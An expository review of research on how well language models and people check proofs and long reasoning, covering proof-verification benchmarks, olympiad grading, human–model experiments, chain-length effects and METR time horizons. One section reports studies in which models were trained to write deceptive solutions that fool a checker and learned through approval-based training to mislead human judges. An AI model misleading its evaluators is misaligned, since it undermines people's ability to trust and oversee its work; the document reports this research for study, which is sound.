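Checking a proof should be easier than finding one, so a small model might be good enough to do it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models checked olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on right proofs and accuracy on wrong ones, ranged from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also much less consistent. When the same model checked a proof three times, its verdicts were up to 25% less likely to agree if it was one of the smaller models.

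Most of the gap between the smaller and large models came from missed errors. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13 percentage points more often, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by about 1 point. Naik and colleagues read some of the failures and found two common patterns. In one, the checker repeated the faulty reasoning and then approved the proof. In the other, it detected that something was missing, supplied the argument itself and gave the author credit for it.

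Asking models for a strict step-by-step check nearly eliminated missed errors in most of them, but also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27 points with this prompt. Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker going step by step may overlook how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent inconsistency.

A better remedy was to use several different instructions. One used the model's habit of filling gaps by telling it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. With a set of 12 instructions, gpt-oss-120b found all but a handful of the errors in 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest single instruction found 108. Rejecting a proof whenever the model objected under any instruction would have produced too many false alarms, since under some instructions it flagged over a third of correct proofs. The final version uses a different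 mix of 12 readings and accepts a proof if at least 8 of them accept it. On one set of proofs, it raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 76% to 85%, and its consistency from 77% to 92%.

### Grading olympiad proofs

A grader has to find an error and judge how much it matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into official solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing errors that should lose a known number of points out of seven. This gave them 48 solutions. They used a weighted kappa to measure agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalises large differences more than small ones.

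Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Models given the official solution and marking scheme scored below 0.70, and the best model without them scored 0.53. A new theorem has no official solution, so 0.53 is the more relevant figure for research.

Most of the models whose grading errors were reported in detail gave scores that were too high, as happens when a grader misses mistakes. Even with the marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the exception, giving 0.7 too few.

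Taking the most common grade from 16 attempts improved agreement by only about 5%. The attempts used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time, so they probably shared most of their mistakes. The jury of gpt-oss-120b copies, which gained much more, used a setting that lets answers vary. Ospanov and colleagues gained more from 16 attempts by first having the model write a defence of every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rated how fair the defences were, rating the promising ones more often. This raised the agreement of Gemini 3 Pro from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its excess from 1.4 points to 0.3. The model must also defend low grades, which may be why it overlooks fewer errors. The method needs an official solution to compare the defences with.

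### Models checking their own work

On DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models, and the other two models that wrote the chains also did worse on their own. He, Li and colleagues take this as a weakness in self-criticism. Another possible explanation for DeepSeek-R1's result is that its chains are harder for any checker. Calculation errors, the easiest kind for most checkers to find, made up only 3% of its errors, against 18% for QwQ, one of the other two models. Isolating self-criticism would require comparing DeepSeek-R1 with other checkers on the same chains.

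Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, provide better evidence. They had 24 models write and check proofs in a very simple formal language, so that a program could decide whether each step was valid. The problems and proofs fill at most a few pages and need no mathematical knowledge. Models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own, and even the best models did this.

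This suggests that a model should check its steps separately, in a fresh context, instead of rereading its own text. In the DeltaBench chains, about two thirds of the passages where a model reconsidered its work were useless.

### Errors that aren't in any one step

Checking steps separately works best when the error is in something the author wrote and a few premises are enough to expose it. Errors of strategy may not fit that description, because every line can be valid even though the approach cannot succeed. On DeltaBench, DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36% for calculation errors but only 23% for errors of strategy.

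Omissions are hard for a similar reason. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models on chains of reasoning about images. The researchers had added a contradiction or an invented detail to the reasoning, or left something out. All six models, like people, were worst at noticing omissions, and the models' verdicts on omissions changed from one attempt to the next.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe three further kinds of error, using the mathematicians' own reports on the first round of First Proof. The first is the smuggled premise, a claim that needs a proof but is presented as common knowledge. One problem asked whether two measures (ways of assigning probabilities) are equivalent. The model called a false equivalence "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and deduced the wrong answer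 from it by valid steps. A checker that accepts that claim as a base claim will find every later step sound. Lean would require a proof of it, but a checker of ordinary text has to decide which claims need one.

The audit found at least one smuggled premise in each of eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. An automatic search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", followed by a model's judgement of each hit, caught them in only four. In the other four, Gemini had used a real theorem or formula where its conditions didn't hold, without any such phrase. To catch that, a checker has to look up the conditions and compare them with the case. Eight proofs of three problems are too few to show how common either kind of smuggled premise is, especially in stronger models.

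The second kind is a proof of the wrong statement. In some attempts at a problem about one family of polynomials, the model substituted a better-known family without saying so. A step-by-step check can't detect this unless someone also compares the conclusion with the original problem. Barkallah and colleagues added such a comparison before their main check of the First Proof solutions.

The third kind arises when each part of an argument is right but the parts don't fit together. A Möbius strip, for example, has only one side, although any short piece of it has two. In a First Proof problem about smoothing a surface with corners, the model correctly showed how to smooth it near each corner but never checked that the separate adjustments were compatible where they overlapped. Someone who checked the proof corner by corner would find nothing wrong, because the missing argument concerns all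 the corners together.

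## Experiments that give people and models the same reasoning

To compare fairly how well people and models check reasoning, an experiment must give both the same arguments and the same question, under similar conditions. The mathematicians at Loughborough judged six short arguments, while GPT-5 checked olympiad solutions, so we can't tell from their scores which checks better. Few experiments come close to a fair comparison, and most of those use short arguments.

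### Noticing an altered step

*Critical or Compliant?*, which found that omissions are the hardest errors to notice, tested both people and models. Each of 800 online workers saw an image and a short description of a social situation, then judged one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some chains were intact, and the others each had one of the alterations in the table below. Of the workers who saw an intact chain, 16% reported an error in it.

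| Alteration | People who reported an error | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Step omitted | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

How well a model detected omissions depended heavily on the wording of the question. With the wording that people received, a model flagged 31% of the chains with omissions and 20% of the intact ones. When the question defined the three kinds of error, it flagged 79% of the chains with omissions, with no more false alarms. When the question also included an instruction to look for missing premises, it flagged 90% of the chains with omissions but also half of the intact ones. People didn't get these definitions, so we don't know how much they would have helped. The paper also contradicts itself about which wording produced the ranges in the table, so those ranges are hard to compare with the human figures.

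People's answers depended on the conclusion. When the verdict disagreed with the benchmark's label, 27% reported an error in an intact chain, compared with 4% when it agreed. Some of these complaints may be fair, since reasoning that reaches a wrong verdict probably contains a mistake. People also noticed omissions more often when the verdict was wrong (48% compared with 31%). But the gap between the rates for chains with omissions and intact chains was 21 points for wrong verdicts and 27 for right ones. Disagreeing with the verdict seems to have made people more likely to object without making them better at telling faulty reasoning from sound reasoning.

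People were less likely to report an error when a chain had a confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt". They reported errors in 41% of confident chains, 47% of neutral ones and 50% of hesitant ones, while their trust in the system barely changed. These averages seem to include chains without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

The workers were non-experts who were paid by the hour and typically spent about seven minutes on the whole task. Some may have thought an omitted step was too obvious to state. The result therefore applies to casual readers of short moral arguments, and a referee looking for gaps in a proof could do much better.

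### Diagnosing long chains

In *When the Chain Breaks*, nine experienced users of reasoning models tried to find the errors in one long chain of thought. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises when the model corrected itself, branched or revised earlier statements. A reader of such a chain has to keep track of which statements the model has since revised or abandoned, whereas a published proof normally leaves out abandoned attempts.

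Another sixteen people tried the study's error-marking tool, which also draws the links between steps. In a 97-step subtraction problem, a mathematics student followed the marked links back from the final answer to the original mistake, where the model had borrowed one from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another participant examined a chain about baseball statistics, in which the model introduced a figure with "I recall" and later treated it as established without new evidence.

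Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. But the researchers didn't report how many errors people found or compare the tool with reading the plain text. One participant said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

The researchers measured how well GPT-5 found errors in 13 chains from DeltaBench, which contained 1,171 checkable sentences. With one prompt, it found an average of 66% of the wrong sentences per chain, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. With a prompt adapted from DeltaBench's own, it found only 4%. The new tool, which combines GPT-5 with web searches and a logic program, found 80%, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Ten people produced the answer key by labelling the sentences and discussing disagreements, so there is no separate human score to compare with these results.

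### Training that changes how solutions read

Training can make a model's solutions easier or harder for people to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct answers made the solutions harder to judge for people with little time. The researchers then trained a model both to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept and to write wrong solutions that would fool it. During this training, people became more accurate at judging the honest solutions and less accurate at judging the deceptive ones. Solutions that convinced the small checker also tended to convince people, whether or not they were correct. The model trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers.

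Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied training that rewards models for answers people are likely to approve of. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. They accepted the models' wrong answers more often after this training, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems, although the models had not become better at either task.

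A 2025 review of the code on the forum LessWrong reported serious bugs that made it unusually easy for the models to earn rewards without answering well. When the reviewers corrected one experiment, they no longer found the effect. They accepted that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but the measured increases are now weak evidence of how strong that incentive is.

### Short deductions

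A syllogism is an argument with two premises. For example, "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists" together imply that some artists are chemists. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models on all 64 types of syllogism and compared their answers with those of 139 people from a 2019 experiment. On the 27 types that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time.

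For the other 37 types, the right answer is "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave. The best model would therefore score only about 32% over all 64 types. People were also reluctant to say that nothing follows, but much less so.

People and models made some of the same mistakes. Told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, but people gave that answer only 3% of the time. The larger PaLM 2 models were also confidently wrong on the syllogisms that misled people most. The comparison favoured the models in one respect, because their answer to each problem was the most common of up to 30 attempts, whereas each person answered once.

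People did far better than models in another comparison, on 12 problems about coloured marbles with three or four premises each. In a 2002 experiment, every participant got every problem right, though not always for the right reason. Mondorf and Plank (2024) gave the same problems to five small or medium-sized open models in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*. The models were right 40% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and their reasoning was sound at most 32% of the time.

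People had pencil and paper, and their most common strategy was to draw a diagram of the possibilities, which no model did. Both people and models sometimes assumed a marble was present and followed the consequences, or linked the premises into a chain of if–then statements. Some in both groups tried to prove that the box contains either a pink marble or a black one but not both by showing only that a pink marble rules out a black one. This is a mistake because the box could still contain neither.

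Both comparisons included models from Meta's Llama 2 family. These models roughly matched people on the syllogisms that have a valid conclusion but were near chance on the marble problems, which people solved perfectly. So whether people or models reason better can depend on the task, even when every argument is only a few steps long. All of these models are well behind current ones.

### Chains of one to four steps

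*Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman) varied the number of steps directly. It used a row of five lights in which each neighbouring pair either always matched or always differed. The 162 participants learned the rule for each pair, then saw the state of one light and predicted the state of another, up to four steps away. They couldn't take notes, and half had only five seconds per question.

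Accuracy fell with distance and under time pressure. Since a light is either on or off, two mistakes cancel out, so the prediction is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. If each step has an error rate p, then over n steps

P(right prediction) = (1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

At p = 10%, this gives 90% for one step and about 70% for four, slightly more than the 66% chance that all four steps are right.

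Under time pressure, people's accuracy fell at every distance, including the single steps they had practised. Prystawski and Goodman had expected people to manage single steps but guess on longer chains. The result fits people hurrying each step and making more mistakes, though the experiment counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which would also lower accuracy everywhere. Small transformers trained on the same lights showed a similar pattern when the researchers took their answers from an earlier layer, which leaves less computation for each step. The researchers made these transformers predict every light along the path, so the transformers are a model of how people might reason, not a test of what language models can do.

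None of these experiments gives people and current models the same deep chain. We have models' scores on deductions 22 levels deep and people's scores on chains of four, but no test of both at depths in between. Such a test would be feasible, since a typical ProLong question of depth 10 uses about 95 rules, which a volunteer could work through on paper in an afternoon. The test should record time and allow both people and models to take notes, because without notes people's scores would mostly reflect the limits of their memory.

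### Inference from uncertain evidence

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing which evidence to collect from drawing a conclusion. The experiment uses a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green, and one button shows red 90% of the time, the others half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is biased.

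Each red result multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. One green result therefore almost cancels three red ones, because 1.8³ × 0.2 is about 1.2. The best possible player presses the most likely available button each time, names the most likely one at the end, and wins 68% of games.

| Players | Lost by pressing less useful buttons | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
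|---|---|---|
| 46 people | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Eight reasoning models at high effort | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People won about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well. Every model, at every setting, chose which buttons to press less well than people did, but the best models made up for this by drawing better conclusions. More reasoning mainly helped models with the conclusion, where it cut their losses by 10.9 points on average, compared with 3.0 points for choosing buttons. The models' weakness in choosing buttons could also matter when they check a long proof, because they have to decide which steps deserve attention, but this experiment didn't test that.

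People and models played under very different conditions. People played 100 games in a one-hour live competition, which allowed an average of at most 36 seconds per game. At high effort, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, or 12 to 18 printed pages, before each button press. People's screens also blocked buttons that were temporarily unavailable, whereas models could waste a turn choosing one. Excluding the games in which this happened didn't change the pattern.

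### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote seven short stories for *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, along with true-or-false statements about what the characters think, feel and know. These mental states can be nested, and a statement's order is the number of mental states it involves. For example, "I think that you believe that she knows" has order 3.

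| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |

The human figures summarise 29,259 responses from British adults, who each judged one statement. Street and colleagues scored a statement as correct if most of the people who saw it were right, so the human score would be 100% even if only 60% of people judged each statement correctly. A single model was therefore compared with the majority vote of many people, not with an average person.

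The abstract says GPT-4 did better than adults at order 6, but the difference was not statistically significant. People were significantly better at order 5. Each accuracy figure comes from 14 statements tested under four conditions, so one difficult statement can change it by 7 percentage points. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the order rose, perhaps because judging a statement with six nested mental states doesn't necessarily take six successive inferences.

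People read the story twice, and being able to see it while answering made no significant difference. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Both models are now old, and small changes to well-known tests of this kind made models of that period fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that many of these failures disappear when the prompt spells out what the change implies. In those cases, the model may have had trouble with the physical situation, such as whether a character can see into a container, rather than with the beliefs.

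### Whether the same problems take longest

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared how long people spend on a problem with how many tokens a reasoning model writes about it. Across four kinds of reasoning, problems that took people longer also had longer chains of thought. The same pattern held between types of problem.

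A match between people's response times and models' token counts doesn't show that they reason in the same way, because longer questions could increase both. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which studies how people and models find the best explanation for some facts, question length alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in people's times. The match remained after the researchers removed the effect of length, so length doesn't fully explain it.

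The number of tokens a model writes doesn't always match how long people take on the same problem. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 questions about invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the ones that took people longer, but the study found no general correspondence between tokens and people's times. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing how much reasoning a model may do doesn't affect how closely its token counts follow people's times, but it tested only two models from one family. Even where token counts and times match, a chain's length indicates only how hard the problem is, not whether the steps are sound.

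More reasoning can also make both people and models perform worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six kinds of task in which psychologists had found that thinking in words harms people's performance. One task was to learn from examples which strings of letters follow a hidden pattern. GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 88% to 64% when it wrote out its reasoning. Models also did clearly worse at recognising faces and at learning categories with exceptions when they wrote out their reasoning.

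Results on the other three tasks were mixed. One of these tasks, deciding whether statements contradict each other, resembles checking an argument. People who first explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true become less likely to notice the contradiction, whereas models generally did better with written reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models could draw on formal logic, which most of the people in those experiments had never studied.

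## Observational studies: what chain length does to scores and grades

Observational studies of reasoning compare the long and short chains that models happen to write. Accuracy often rises with length, peaks and then falls, and wrong answers tend to come with more reasoning than right ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns across several studies. The same patterns would appear if hard questions caused both long reasoning and mistakes, so they don't show that long reasoning causes mistakes.

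### Harder questions draw longer reasoning

Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 30% of hard ones, however much it writes. It writes a long chain for 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. If there are as many easy questions as hard ones, its short chains are right 78% of the time and its long ones 42%. This 36-point gap comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions, since length has no effect on accuracy in this example.

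In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a document supports a claim. They sorted about 29,000 test cases into ten groups by the length of the model's reasoning. The model was most accurate in the middle groups. It accepted claims too readily after very short reasoning and rejected too many after very long reasoning. Rao and colleagues write that length doesn't cause these differences, because longer chains go with harder cases.

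Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) found a similar curve in *RPCBench*, where they gave models requests for recommendations that contained a faulty premise. In one, a user wants a book in large print, but the catalogue doesn't list font sizes. The main score, which combines noticing the fault, locating it and handling it well, peaked at 0.56 in the third-shortest tenth of each model's responses and fell to 0.30 in the longest tenth. The score for noticing the fault peaked later, in the seventh tenth. The decline remained after adjusting statistically for the model, the type of fault and the length of the input, but this can't remove unmeasured differences in difficulty. Chen and colleagues also capped responses at 6,000 tokens, so some of the longest reasoning may have left too little room for a complete answer.

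*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about the structure of molecules. The ten best models all wrote more, on average, when they were wrong. Yet switching gpt-oss-120b from medium to high reasoning effort raised its score from 27% to 48%. So a model can benefit from reasoning more even if its wrong answers are longer, on average, than its right ones.

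One way to allow for difficulty is to compare written reasoning with direct answers to the same questions. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did this with 95 models on 87 tasks based on medical records and consultations. Asking for written reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models. In the four models examined more closely, the loss grew with the length of the reasoning, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o. Direct answers to the same questions got worse much more slowly, so general difficulty doesn't explain the whole loss. But writing out the reasoning may also help least on the questions that draw the longest reasoning, for instance because the record is long and disorganised.

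Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ELAIPBENCH*, report a possible counterexample to the explanation by difficulty. The models they tested wrote equally long chains for easy and hard questions about research papers, but very long chains still often led to wrong answers. However, every model got fewer than 1% of the hard questions right, which is much worse than guessing and may point to mistakes in the answer key.

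### Several attempts at the same question

A better way to remove the effect of difficulty is to ask a model the same question many times. *Don't Overthink it* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 attempts per question from each of four reasoning models. The table shows the models' average accuracy on three mathematics competitions when the researchers always picked the shortest attempt, a random one or the longest.

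| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63% | 48% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 60% | 56% | 38% |
| QwQ-32B | 71% | 69% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full version | 83% | 78% | 59% |

The models also wrote up to 2.9 times as much on the hardest third of questions as on the easiest third. So hard questions need more reasoning, but among attempts at the same question, longer ones are more often wrong.

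Even this doesn't show that length causes the errors, because an attempt that goes wrong early may run longer if the model detects an inconsistency and starts again. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however" as signs of backtracking. The distilled version of R1 averaged 95 such words per correct attempt and 352 per incorrect one.

Chain length can only affect accuracy on problems that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly and almost always failed above twelve, however much it wrote. For sizes in between, its accuracy rose and then fell as its chains got longer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports the same pattern for questions that a model solves on some attempts but not others.

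Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, paired a short and a long attempt by the same model at the same question, but only if both followed the same plan. In one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 before pairing and about zero after it. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer attempts were only half a percentage point less accurate. Where longer attempts did better, as in some distilled versions of R1, the model used the helpful extra text to check results rather than restate them.

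To control length, they then rewrote chains in a concise and a wordy form with the same calculations, hiding the numbers so that the model couldn't copy the answer. The wordy versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, while meaningless filler of the same length didn't help. Wordiness by itself seems to do little harm. But the comparison leaves out attempts in which the model changed its plan, so it doesn't show whether a long search for a new plan is worthwhile.

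The length of the text a model reads raises similar problems. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) compared questions within each task and found that longer texts lowered scores by 1.2 points when questions needed little reasoning and by 1.8 when they needed much, a difference that could be due to chance. ProLong varied the amount of reading separately from the depth of reasoning and found much larger effects of both. Length can also distort measurements of a model's internals. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that the correlation between a problem's difficulty and the directness of the model's internal path changed sign after a correction for length.

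### Scoring steps, chains or answers

Scores also depend on what counts as a success. Suppose one model gets 98% of steps right and another 99.5%, with errors equally likely at every step.

| Steps in the chain | Chains entirely right, first model | Chains entirely right, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.7% |

The models' scores differ by 1.5 points at every length when each step is graded separately. If whole chains are graded instead, the gap is 23 points at 20 steps, 48 at 100 and less than one at 1,000. A test of very short or very long chains would make the models look almost equal.

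Different measures can also rank models in different orders. Imagine three models that each write 100 chains of 20 steps.

| Model | Faulty chains | Wrong steps in each faulty chain | Faulty chains with a right answer | Step score | Chain score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 10 | 98% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 50 | 3 | 40 | 92.5% | 50% | 90% |

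Each model comes first on one measure. A is best for someone who plans to correct the chains by hand, because it leaves only 40 steps to fix. B is best for producing proofs, and C for producing answers whose reasoning nobody will read. C's faulty chains often reach the right answer because mistakes can cancel out, affect only a side remark or get corrected along the way.

Real models can also do much better on answers than on proofs. In Hassid and colleagues' experiment, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right number on 83% of attempts at a 2025 competition. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version on 200 proof problems, from middle-school to undergraduate level, and only 37% of its proofs were entirely correct. The earlier R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 all scored below 15%. The two sets of problems differ, so the gap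 doesn't measure how often R1 reached a right number by bad reasoning. The grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also strict and sometimes rejected valid proofs that used unfamiliar theorems.

Whole-chain scores are easy to misread when errors cluster. Bartmann and colleagues asked models up to five questions about a molecule at once and gave credit only if every answer was right. A model that answers single questions correctly with probability p should then score pⁿ on n questions, if its errors are independent. All of the best models scored above pⁿ, and the researchers concluded that answering several questions together helps. But a mix of easy and hard molecules would also produce scores above pⁿ, even if answering questions together didn't help, because errors would cluster on the hard molecules. Adding questions made slightly more individual questions solvable than it made unsolvable,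 which is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

### Task duration as a stand-in for length

Nobody can count the steps in most practical work, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. The model itself usually takes much less time.

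According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer.
4. The horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50%.

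Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can score them. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems don't depend on one another. Duration is therefore meant to reflect something like a chain of dependent steps, but a task can also take people a long time because it involves a lot of reading or typing.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his constant-hazard model, an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. With t for the task's duration and T for the 50% horizon,

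P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

This is the formula (1 − e)^n with minutes in place of steps. METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at about 137 minutes, which implies a 0.5% chance of failure per minute. GPT-5 would then be 80% reliable on 44-minute tasks and 99% reliable only on two-minute tasks. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

The next table compares Ord's curve with a logistic curve on which doubling a task's duration halves the odds of success.

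| Task duration | Constant hazard | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 80% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 67% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 33% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

Ord's curve and the logistic curve are close for short tasks and differ mainly for long ones, where METR has the fewest tasks. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early results fairly well, although it has only one adjustable number and the logistic curve has two. The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark also found a steady error rate in two of its three kinds of problem.

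Results from repeated attempts at the same task are evidence against a single hazard rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, only 3% of tasks would have the same result six times in a row. Whether GPT-5 succeeds therefore depends much more on which task it gets than on random failures during the task. The average success rate over many tasks can still resemble Ord's curve, but the curve doesn't reliably predict how a model will do on a particular task.

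People fit the constant-hazard model less well than the early AI agents did. Ord noted that their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes. The decline could also be slower because some testers were more skilled than others, as happens with any mixture of easy and hard cases. The blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that some people failed for reasons unrelated to reasoning, such as giving up or hitting an eight-hour limit. Newer models seem to have caught up with people. A commenter on the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* wrote that the slope of the curve for Claude 4.5 had basically reached the human slope, and suggested that METR would get a better human curve by giving its testers stronger incentives.

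### When models outgrow the tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the following horizons, in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks | Larger set | Confidence interval, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

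GPT-5's horizon grew by 55%, mostly because METR changed the tasks. On the original tasks, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 165 days since 2023. On the larger set, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. Only 31 of the larger set's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those.

When a model solves almost every task, it fails too rarely to show where its success rate drops to half, so its time horizon has to be extrapolated. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger task set as nearly saturated. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling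 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

Since May 2026, METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model can do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model prioritised poorly in an open-ended task. An upper limit is also hard to estimate from a separate set of questions for models that answer without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of them, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

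METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. It also added tasks that require judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A time horizon based on tasks that a program can score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can check a long argument in ordinary language.

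### Judges who prefer longer answers

When no program can score an answer, a person or another model has to, and both tend to favour longer answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded them with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude each rated the padded answer higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. The organisers of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, reported in 2024 that length predicted the votes better than any formatting feature they examined.

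Longer answers are sometimes better, so a preference for them isn't always a bias. To separate bias from quality, Dubois and colleagues changed only the length instructions they gave one model in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), and had a model judge compare the results with its usual answers. The model won 23% of comparisons when told to be brief and 64% when told to be wordy.

Their correction uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model that wrote the answer, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. They then recalculate each verdict as if both answers had the same length. This narrowed the range to between 42% and 52%, and raised the correlation between the test's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's users also like long answers, so the judge had apparently favoured length even more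 than people do. Chatbot Arena later adopted a similar correction for its own votes.

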